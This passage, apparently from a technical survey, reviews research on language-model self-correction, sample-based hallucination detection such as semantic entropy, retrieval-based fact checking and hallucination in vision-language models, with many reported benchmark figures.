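In 2023, several papers reported that models could improve their reasoning by criticising their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated such experiments at Google DeepMind. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and then answered again:

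| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The prompt probably contributed to GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonsenseQA. Asking a model to find problems implies that there are some, and the wrong options in this test are often fairly plausible. With the more neutral "Verify whether your answer is correct", GPT-4-Turbo lost at most 2.5 points. But Llama 2 fell from 64% to 24% on CommonsenseQA with the same wording, so a better prompt doesn't solve the problem for every model.

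The earlier gains had come from a flaw in the experiments. After each round, the researchers compared the model's answer with the right one and stopped if it matched. This prevents all false alarms, so f is zero and revision can't lower accuracy. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. Replacing the revisions with random guesses would have given 87.9%, because each question has five options and a program that tries two of the remaining four after a wrong answer will find the right one half the time. Users can't decide when to stop this way because they don't have the right answer.

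Other gains came from poor first prompts. One test asked for text that used 20–30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt made clear that all of them had to appear. In the original study, self-correction raised concept coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues included the requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after.

They also argued that researchers should compare self-correction with other methods that use the same amount of computation. With nine responses each, a simple majority vote scored 88.2% on GSM8K, while a debate among three copies of a model, which had looked successful before this comparison, scored 83.0%.

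Kamoi and colleagues found similar flaws across the literature up to May 2024. They concluded that no major study had shown a model correcting itself on general tasks, under fair conditions, using feedback it was prompted to produce. Models could revise well when they received reliable feedback, for example from running a program, so the main difficulty was producing that feedback. Training could also help, although many of the successful methods used more than 100,000 examples.

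In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had the model assume each candidate answer was correct and work backwards to check it against the original problem. This improved results on arithmetic and logic problems, but the model used the resulting scores only to choose among its existing answers, not to revise them, so the improvement doesn't show that a model can correct itself.

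### Newer models and prompted revision

The surveys attributed failed self-correction to poor error detection, but newer experiments also find that models have trouble fixing the errors they detect. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-step task to human annotators and five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. On a mathematics test with four options, the models changed wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. They were clearly detecting errors, but their accuracy hardly changed. The human annotators' average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%.

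The formula above shows how a model can detect errors this well and still not improve its accuracy. Suppose that 20% of answers are wrong and that changing a wrong answer makes it right one time in three, as random guessing would. Changing a right answer always makes it wrong, and there are four right answers for every wrong one. The model would then have to change wrong answers at 12 times the rate it changes right ones to break even.

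To test only whether models could fix their errors, Tao and colleagues told them whether their answers were right. DeepSeek-R1 then corrected 41% of its errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 33%. The other two models corrected only 17%, half the rate expected from picking another option at random. They presumably kept their first answer or switched to another tempting wrong one.

Tao and colleagues conclude that revision without new information amounts to generating another answer. That fits their results, but their prompt asked models to agree or disagree with an answer attributed to another annotator, which may have encouraged changes. In a separate test on film ratings, revision made every model worse, but a prompt that allowed changes only for a specific error reduced the decline.

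The conclusion also doesn't hold when the question contains everything needed to check an answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on SAT, a type of logic puzzle. The model must assign "true" or "false" to each variable so that every condition, such as "A or not B", holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. Self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on average and raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 97% to 100%.

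Their counts of corrected and ruined answers make it possible to work out when revision pays. BBEH in this table is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions:

| Model and test | Wrong at first | Share of wrong answers corrected | Share of right answers ruined | Break-even error rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 21% | 68% | 0.5% | 0.7% | +14.1 points |
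| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 65% | 20% | 38% | 66% | −0.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE multiple choice | 87% | 17% | 63% | 78% | +6.5 points |

On SAT, revision is worthwhile even for a model that is almost always right. The gain on HLE is much less impressive. DeepSeek changed most of its right answers to wrong ones and still improved, because so few of its first answers were right. Its first score of 13.5% is about what guessing would achieve on multiple-choice questions, so almost any change would do little harm.

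Within BBEH, models improved more on tasks whose answers are easier to verify, and little or not at all on tasks such as recommending a film. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with voting or other ways to use the extra computation, so the objection from Huang and colleagues still applies.

### Reasoning models that check without being asked

Reasoning models often continue after reaching an answer, with phrases such as "let me double-check". To study what this achieves, Kang, Deng and colleagues (*First Try Matters*, 2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests, and used another model to find every point where a trace reached a candidate answer.

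Over 90% of the checks the models made after their first answer confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer used 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4–3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The models checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The checks helped on balance, which is better than the losses in the 2023 experiments. The study counts only what happens after the first complete answer, so it excludes mistakes that a model corrects partway through a calculation. Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models are good at making such corrections.

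Training on traces with many checks improves models, but mainly by improving their first answers. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on traces that stopped after either the first or the sixth candidate answer, with the same total number of tokens. The longer traces raised accuracy by 4.05 points more than the shorter ones, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

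Other studies also find that reasoning models' checks rarely change much. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that most rechecks during reasoning just confirm earlier results. *FoE* (2026) examined traces with several solutions and found that the first solution tended to be the best, and that the models reflected less often and less thoroughly in later ones.

Better prompts may still help these models correct themselves. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), models that were explicitly asked to reflect more deeply fixed 69.3% of the cases where self-correction had previously failed. Because this test covered only failures, it doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would turn into wrong ones.

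Another option is to train models to correct themselves. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) trained models on their own successful critiques and then rewarded effective reflection, which improved accuracy and self-correction. The method needs the correct answers during training to select the critiques, and small models gained little from training on those critiques.

### Is checking easier than producing?

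Most of these methods assume that recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding it. This is true of some calculations. In the Game of 24, for example, a player must combine four given numbers to make 24. Finding a combination may take many attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation.

Facts are different because there is nothing to calculate. People can often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, looked for the same effect in language models. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. During training, they repeatedly asked each model to name the answer and to judge whether a proposed answer was correct.

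The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the earlier ones before they lost the ability to recognise them. Davidson and colleagues measured recognition against a baseline of 50%, because random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real facts. They could neither recognise nor produce the most obscure ones, could recognise but not produce some others, and could do both with well-documented ones. They could not produce winning lottery numbers, which few pages repeat, for any year.

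In the middle stage, a model may notice that its answer is wrong without being able to name the right one, so d is high and r is low. A check can then justify deleting a claim or abstaining, but it can't supply a correction.

Recognising a fact is also easier when someone else proposes the wrong answer. When a model checks its own work, the wrong answer is the one it already rated most likely. This may be why *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results from having models score their own answers and keep the best ones. Larger models improved at mathematics, but most models gained nothing on information retrieval, and very small models gained nothing even on mathematics.

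A separate factual question can avoid some of this bias. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on requests such as naming a politician born in New York City. They selected wrong answers that each model could identify as wrong when asked separate questions, such as where Hillary Clinton was born. When allowed to continue writing after these answers, the models took back at most 26% of them.

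Measurements inside the models suggested that this happened because, right after giving the answer, the models represented it much like a true statement, even though their replies to separate questions contradicted it. When Yang and Jia shifted this internal signal towards "false", the models took back more than 70% of their answers, including right ones. These results support the use of separate prompts in factored CoVe.

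A separate prompt doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong answer again. Davidson and colleagues found that models trained on a changed fact gave the new answer when asked to name it, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to judge them. A yes-or-no check would therefore accept the outdated answer, whereas an open question could catch it. If a model has learned only the outdated answer, neither kind of question will reveal the problem.

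Such consistent errors may be less common than one would expect. Polat and colleagues predicted that models would repeat the same wrong formula for rare compounds, so comparing samples would miss the errors. Instead, the samples usually differed, and comparing them caught 86% of the errors on rare formulas. The differences showed that the models were guessing, but the right formula was not among the guesses.

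## Checks that use repeated samples or outside evidence

Repeated samples can show that a model is guessing, while documents, databases and tools can supply facts it never learned. The two kinds of check catch different errors, and both take more computation than a single prompt.

### Voting on an answer

Because a language model picks its tokens partly at random, the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and a different answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this into a method. They gave a model a chain-of-thought prompt, sampled 40 reasoning traces, ignored everything except the final answers and took the most common one. The chosen answer is the a that maximises

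Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

where aᵢ is the answer from trace i, and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The idea is that correct reasoning can reach the same answer by several routes, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

These are the results for Google's PaLM 540B, with the net share of errors that voting removed:

| Test | One answer | Vote among 40 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
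| GSM8K (word problems) | 56.5% | 74.4% | 41% |
| StrategyQA (combining facts) | 75.3% | 81.6% | 26% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0% | 80.7% | 8% |

Giving more weight to traces that the model assigned a higher probability did no better than a plain count (74.1% on GSM8K), because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities.

A vote over repeated samples can pick the right answer even if most samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. If seven wrong answers share the other 70% equally, each gets 10%, and with enough samples the right answer almost always wins. But if a single wrong answer gets 40%, a large enough vote almost always picks that one, and a single sample would be right more often. The guide's statement that accuracy keeps rising with more samples, with diminishing returns after about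 40, therefore can't hold for every question.

Voting also needs answers that software can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. It doesn't work for biographies, because no two samples are the same.

### Checking each sentence against other samples

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, extends the comparison to longer texts. The model writes its answer and then responds to the same prompt again, for example 20 times. In one version, a language model judges whether each new response supports each sentence of the original answer. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's score. If 17 of 20 responses fail to support a sentence about someone's birthplace, the sentence scores 0.85, which suggests that the model made the birthplace up.

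To check an eight-sentence biography, this version needs 20 more biographies and 160 short comparisons. It can also penalise true details that the other samples omit, because one biography may cover a person's family and another her career without the two disagreeing.

### Semantic entropy

Differences in wording are another problem, because a program that compares text would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as two different answers to a question about the capital of France. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues therefore measured how much the answers vary in meaning.

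Their method samples ten answers and groups them into clusters. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model judges. In the simpler version, which works without access to the model's probabilities, p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c, and the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

The paper uses natural logarithms, which only changes the scale. One of its questions asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The right answer is the protein variant KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers G12D. Suppose that six of ten answers say G12C in various wordings, three say G12D and one names a different protein. The entropy is then

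0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.30 bits

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 3.32 bits if all ten differed. An application can abstain, warn the user or start a search when the entropy exceeds a set threshold. In this example, an application with a threshold of 1 bit would withhold an answer that was right six times out of ten.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 would be chance. Entropy based on exact wording reached 0.69, and a method that shows the model its sampled answers and asks whether the main one is true reached 0.70. Disagreement in meaning between answers was a better warning of error than the model's own judgment, though asking the model worked better with larger models and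 may have caught up since.

For biographies, the researchers split the text into claims and had a model write questions for each claim to answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. This avoids the problem with omitted details, because every new answer addresses the same point. On 150 claims about 21 little-known people, the method separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

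The clustering can be too strict. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it gave the full date, 1 October 1998, in some samples and only the year in others. The software treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. Numbers are difficult for the same reason, because someone has to decide how close two values must be to count as one answer. This may partly explain why comparing samples worked so badly for formation energies in the chemistry tests.

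Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them adds more. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster, in both directions. That takes 18 short comparisons if all ten answers agree and up to 90 if they all differ, so the check takes the most computation on questions the model can't answer reliably.

### What agreement can't reveal

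Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would change them. If a model learned a common misconception from its training text, it may repeat it in all ten samples. The semantic entropy is then zero, as it would be for a well-known fact. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* raises the same objection for explanations, which can be invalid even when the model gives them with high confidence.

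It's unclear how many errors are of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must be a large share, because semantic entropy outperformed a detector trained on examples of all sorts of errors. This evidence is indirect, since that detector may have been weak. Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning before answering can make some of these signals less useful.

The medical review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a "safety gate" because it needs no retraining and works with different models. Such a gate suits questions that a doctor can answer when the model abstains. Passing the gate shouldn't count as confirmation, because a wrong dose would pass if the model gave it ten times out of ten.

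### From a claim to a search to a revision

Outside evidence can expose a consistent mistake. In 2022, Gao, Dai and colleagues described a procedure for this in *RARR*, short for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision. Suppose a draft states that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. RARR would handle it as follows:

1. A language model turns the draft's claims into questions, such as "Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?"
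2. A search engine looks for pages that answer each question, and the software selects the most relevant passage. Here it would name Jon Fosse.
3. The model compares the passage with the draft and decides whether they disagree.
4. If they do, the model changes the draft to fit the passage. The software rejects the edit if it alters too much of the text.
5. The system returns the revised text along with the passages it relied on.

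The procedure resembles chain-of-verification, except that the answer used for checking comes from a web page instead of the model's weights. The limit on editing prevents the method from improving results only by deleting text. Gao and colleagues measured both how much of the revised text had support and how much of the original remained.

*CRITIC*, by Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), lets the model choose a tool that suits the task, such as a search engine for facts or a program interpreter for calculations. The model then uses the tool's result to revise its answer.

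The software company Leni uses a tool-based check when its product edits spreadsheets, which Dastidar (2026) measured in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*. The model that writes a formula doesn't have access to the value the formula produces, so the system recalculates the file in LibreOffice, a free office program. A small model trained for the purpose then compares the values with the task. If something looks wrong, the first model tries again.

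On 400 tasks, the check caught about 20% of errors, and the model fixed about 75% of those. This corrected six tasks and raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 91.25%. When the model that wrote the spreadsheet also did the comparison, only two tasks were corrected. These counts are small, and the company was testing its own product, but the result agrees with the earlier evidence that models are bad at judging their own work. Both versions of the check used the recalculated values, so outside evidence doesn't help much if the model that reads it overlooks the error.

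Even a weak check could matter more in long tasks. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. With the same catch and fix rates at every step and no damage from false alarms, Dastidar's formula gives about 65%. The study doesn't confirm that prediction.

### Systems that search while they answer

Many current systems look up evidence before the model has written a complete draft. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Newer models can also run searches themselves, read the results and change the query until they have enough information. Li and colleagues write in their survey that retrieval also makes answers easier to trace to a source and lets developers update facts without retraining the model.

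Reasoning combined with web search works very well for short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with both answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. That is close to the highest score possible, because the test itself contains errors.

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to be more difficult. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two responses, another language model writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The model being tested must cite a source for its factual claims.

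The automatic judge extracts individual claims and searches for the source each one cites. It runs up to five rounds of searches per claim, and it opens web pages and PDFs instead of relying on search-engine snippets. It then selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the judge counts the claim as a hallucination. For programming, it looks for invented packages, functions and installation commands.

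The table gives hallucination rates, which are shares of claims in the first three rows and shares of whole responses for programming:

| Subject | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 46.4% | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 79.4% | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 72.7% | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
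| Programming | 36.8% | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 58.8% | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate by 5 percentage points, and search lowered it by another 15.6. Search helped most in research and medicine. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on law and Opus 4.5 on programming, but both increases are small enough to be chance. The paper's website, HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, lists both models at about 30% with search, which makes GPT-5.2 look better than it should.

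These rates count a true statement with a wrong citation as a hallucination, so they don't mean that 84% of what Opus 4.5 wrote about research without search was false. Without search, the model has to recall both the finding and the paper it came from. The questions are also deliberately hard, and both models date from late 2025, so newer models may do better.

The judge makes mistakes too. On more than 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. SAFE, an older checker that reads only search snippets, agreed with them 81.8% of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

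Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response appeared again in later turns. Hallucination rates rose over the conversation in the subjects that required citations. They fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

On the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted missing or incorrect references separately from claims that the cited source didn't support:

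| Model | Wrong reference, without → with search | Unsupported claim, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

Search mostly solved the problem of invented references, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims still had citations to sources that didn't support them. For example, one response said that the SimpleQA paper covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation is correct, but the benchmark requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who only checks that the paper exists would miss this error.

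One reason is that the models often couldn't open the PDFs they found, so they had only a paper's title and perhaps its summary. Opus 4.5 also cited more encyclopaedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Some of Opus 4.5's advantage may therefore come from citing sources that are easier to read.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models often add unsupported or contradictory statements even when the relevant documents are in the prompt.

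### Evidence that misleads the check

A search can also return the wrong document, such as a page about another person with the same name or an outdated version of a guideline. The model may report that document accurately and still give a false answer. Fan and colleagues treat retrieval errors as a separate problem, so HalluHard isn't designed to catch them, and a claim that matches an unsuitable source can pass.

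A source and a claim can both be right but describe different conditions. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 93 °C at an altitude of 2,000 metres. A program that compares the second figure with a standard table would report an error, and a model that relies on the table would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The false alarms about band gaps in the chemistry tests arose this way. A check on numbers therefore needs to compare units, date and method as well as value.

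Irrelevant evidence can also make a model abstain when it could have answered correctly from memory. The clinical review counts the ability to refuse when no evidence is found as an advantage of RAG, which is sensible for drug doses. But every system that answers from documents has to either abstain when search fails or fall back on the model's memory. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model can answer 60% of questions correctly from memory and that search returns nothing useful for 20 out of 100. If the model may use only the documents, it abstains on all 20, including about 12 that it could have answered correctly. Letting it use memory would recover those 12 answers but risk up to 8 false ones.

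### Cost, coverage and the errors each method removes

| Method | Extra work | Errors it can remove | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | One more prompt, or dozens for factored checks of a long text | Faulty steps and facts that the model has stored but failed to recall | Facts missing from the weights |
| Repeated samples | Often 10 to 40 answers, plus comparisons | Guesses that vary, by choosing another answer or abstaining | Mistakes that the model repeats |
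| Outside evidence | Searching and reading for each claim | False claims that an accessible source contradicts | Claims that no source covers, and sources that the model misreads |

Repeated sampling can flag guesses on almost any question with a clear answer, including questions about private documents or very recent events. Search helps only if someone has published the answer where the system can read it.

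Fan and colleagues paid about $0.11 in search fees to check ten responses containing roughly 120 claims, or about a tenth of a cent per claim. Most of the cost came from the language model that read the search results. Their judge took about as long as OpenAI's web search agent and cost about a third as much. Human annotators needed around ten hours for the same responses.

A system can also use sampling to decide when to search. *Verify-and-Edit* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) samples several reasoning traces and looks for evidence only if no answer has a clear majority. The model then turns the statements in its reasoning into questions, answers them from the retrieved text, corrects the reasoning and answers again. This saves searches, but the system doesn't check mistakes that the model repeats in every sample. Saving searches also made more sense when searching was difficult to set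 up, since ten samples can now cost more than looking up a simple fact.

Searching only when the model abstains uses even fewer resources, but is less reliable. In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure but real artworks and papers and about invented ones. The models often abstained on the invented items and were more likely to guess about the real ones. The researchers suspect that a few traces in the training text are enough to make an answer seem possible without making it reliable. Searching by default is therefore safer for obscure facts than waiting for the model to abstain.

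## Questions about images, recordings and videos

Reasoning before answering helps vision-language models with geometry problems and logic puzzles. On simpler questions about what a photograph shows, it often changes little and sometimes lowers accuracy. These models rarely lack the fact they need, because the picture in the prompt usually contains the answer. But they can misread the picture, or read it correctly and then answer with what is typical instead of what it shows.

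### How a picture becomes part of the prompt

A language model works on tokens, so software must first turn an image into tokens. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) describes the usual design. A vision encoder converts the image into a list of vectors, each of which mostly describes one small square of it. An adapter then converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the form the language model uses for words. The model receives the visual tokens and the question as one sequence and continues it with text.

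Some models merge neighbouring visual tokens to save computation, and the Qwen models reduce the number of tokens to a quarter this way. For example, if an encoder cuts a photograph of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels into squares 16 pixels wide, it produces 4,096 tokens, which merging reduces to 1,024. A person in the background may take up only two or three of these.

Reasoning can't restore detail that this stage has lost. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs. With at most 256 visual tokens per image, the model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly without reasoning and 58.1% with chain-of-thought. With 1,024 to 2,560 visual tokens and no reasoning, it answered 82.7% correctly.

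When a model describes a picture, a hallucination is an object, attribute or relation that the picture doesn't show, such as a dog on an empty sofa or a blue car described as red. For a recording or video, it can also be a sound or an event that never occurs.

### Tests that count invented objects

CHAIR, from 2018, compares the objects named in a caption with human labels for the same photograph:

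CHAIRᵢ = (mentions of absent objects) / (all mentions of objects)

CHAIRₛ = (captions with at least one absent object) / (all captions)

If a caption names five objects and one is not in the image, its CHAIRᵢ is 20%. A model can lower both CHAIR scores by naming fewer objects, a weakness FActScore shares. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) therefore also reports the F1 score, which also falls when a caption leaves out objects that are in the image.

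POPE, from 2023, tests models with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?". Some questions are about objects that are not in the photograph. These are chosen at random, from the most common objects, or from those that usually appear alongside the objects shown. The last version, called adversarial, is the hardest, because a model that relies on expectation will say there is a fork when the photograph shows only a plate.

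Both tests cover only whether an object is present. AMBER adds attributes and relations, and *Hallucination-aware intermediate representation edit in large vision-language models* (2026) reports that it has 1,004 description tasks and 14,216 questions with fixed answers. Other newer tests check whether the answer depends on the picture at all. BEAF repeats a question after editing an object out of the photograph. VLMs-are-Biased shows familiar things with a detail changed, such as an animal with an extra leg. UNREAL, introduced in *Genesis* (2026), has 600 science and logic questions whose pictures contradict textbook expectations.

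The newer tests have not fully replaced the old ones. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (November 2026) still reports results on POPE and CHAIR, using LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models from 2023. We can't infer much about current models from improvements on such old ones.

### Reasoning models compared with their originals

*Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) reported an early failure of chain-of-thought reasoning in small models trained on school science questions. Without access to the pictures, a model that wrote its reasoning first scored about 12 points lower than one that answered directly. It made up details, such as which poles of two magnets faced each other, and then reasoned correctly from them to a wrong answer. Giving the model the visual information corrected roughly 60% of these mistakes.

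Current models do receive the picture, but a similar problem appeared when developers trained them to reason at length. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. All eight scored lower on five perception tests, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four. Scores fell less for models trained only by reinforcement learning than for those first trained to imitate written reasoning.

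The team also built RH-Bench, with 500 perception questions and 500 reasoning questions. They varied how long the models reasoned by limiting the number of tokens, adding the word "Wait", or shifting the models' internal signals. As reasoning got longer, accuracy on both kinds of question usually rose and then fell, but it peaked at shorter lengths for perception questions. On both kinds, models did worse with an empty reasoning section than with normal reasoning.

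All of these models came from Qwen2.5-VL. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions about training are observational. A model trained heavily on mathematics might become worse at describing photographs even if its reasoning trace did no harm.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, found the same pattern on AMBER with two reasoning models, but both also came from Qwen2.5-VL. They also found that the final answer usually contained a hallucination when the trace mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, and almost never did otherwise. Hard images could cause errors in both the trace and the answer, so this doesn't prove that one led to the other, but it fits the evidence that false facts in text-only traces go along with wrong answers.

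### Does the text crowd out the picture?

The usual explanation is visual forgetting. When the model writes a token, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. As the trace grows, more of this weight goes to the model's own words and less to the picture. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes an early "glance" at the image, followed by long stretches in which the model hardly uses it.

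A falling share of attention is weak evidence on its own that a model is neglecting the picture, because attention weights always add up to 1. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 visual tokens and 50 question tokens, the picture gets 95% of it. After a reasoning trace of 1,000 tokens, the picture gets 49%, although the model still spreads its attention evenly. The model may also need the picture less once it has taken in the relevant details.

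In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) stopped three models at various points in their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. On two tests that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy peaked partway through the reasoning and then dropped by over 2 points. They also had GPT-5 classify the mistakes of one model, Vision-R1. It classified about 55% as misreadings of the picture and 33% as errors of logic.

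Of the misreadings, 32% were recoverable, meaning that the model gave the right answer at some earlier stopping point. The paper's introduction wrongly calls this a majority. Even 32% is generous, as the paper notes, because a lucky guess at any of several stopping points counted. In the other two thirds or so, the model was wrong at every point tested, so forgetting can't easily explain those errors.

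The researchers then reinserted the picture at four points in the trace, which raised average accuracy by around 1.5 points over normal reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back" also helped, but less. This experiment is better evidence for forgetting than the attention measurements because only the inserted material changed. It suggests that the effect is real but small.

Other researchers focus on what the model writes rather than how much. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) treats "divergent thinking" as a key cause of hallucination. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) finds that words such as "however" and "wait" mark points where the reasoning can change direction. Both explanations are compatible with forgetting.

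Most proposed remedies involve further training, which a user can't do with a prompt. Tian and colleagues inserted true and false claims about the picture into the model's reasoning during training and rewarded it for judging them correctly, which improved results by 2–4% over strong alternatives. *Reasoning Matters* (2026) trained models to prefer reasoning with fewer hallucinations, which raised F1 on POPE by about 2%. *Remember-R1* (2026), a model trained to keep using visual evidence, used the picture better than the original model did, but its attention to the picture still declined as it reasoned.

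### Which questions benefit from reasoning

Results also depend on the model. Sammani and colleagues tested 13 models that had no special reasoning mode, with and without the instruction to think step by step. These are some of their results, with accuracy before and after adding the instruction:

| Model | RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | HallusionBench (illusions, charts, edited images) | WeMath (mathematics) |
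|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.2% → 65.9% | 72.0% → 69.6% | 58.3% → 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.7% → 67.6% | 75.0% → 73.0% | 73.0% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.5% → 72.0% | 73.0% → 76.6% | 57.8% → 74.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.3% → 74.6% | 74.8% → 78.1% | 66.0% → 79.4% |

On HallusionBench, the prompt lowered accuracy for two of the three Qwen2.5-VL models but raised it for all four Qwen3-VL models. Much of the 2025 evidence against visual reasoning came from the older family, so it may not apply to newer ones. But HallusionBench also tests visual reasoning, so part of the gain could come from better reasoning. On RealWorldQA, which mostly tests spatial perception, six of the seven Qwen models did worse with the prompt.

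Ding and colleagues compared two ways of spending more computation on Qwen3-VL-8B. One was chain-of-thought with a vote among five traces, and the other was a larger number of visual tokens:

| Test | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | More visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse (geometry) | 54.1% | 72.5% | 56.2% |
| DynaMath (mathematics) | 39.8% | 70.6% | 42.2% |
| V\* (small objects) | 59.2% | 58.1% | 82.7% |
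| BEAF (object presence) | 84.1% | 79.7% | 86.5% |

Most of the BEAF answers that chain-of-thought changed from right to wrong were about an object edited out of the photograph. The model inferred from the rest of the scene that the object was there. In one case, it concluded that there was a horse because it took a person for a mounted police officer. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't suit this kind of question. InternVL3.5-8B didn't have this problem, and its accuracy rose slightly with chain-of-thought, from 75.4% to 76.3%.

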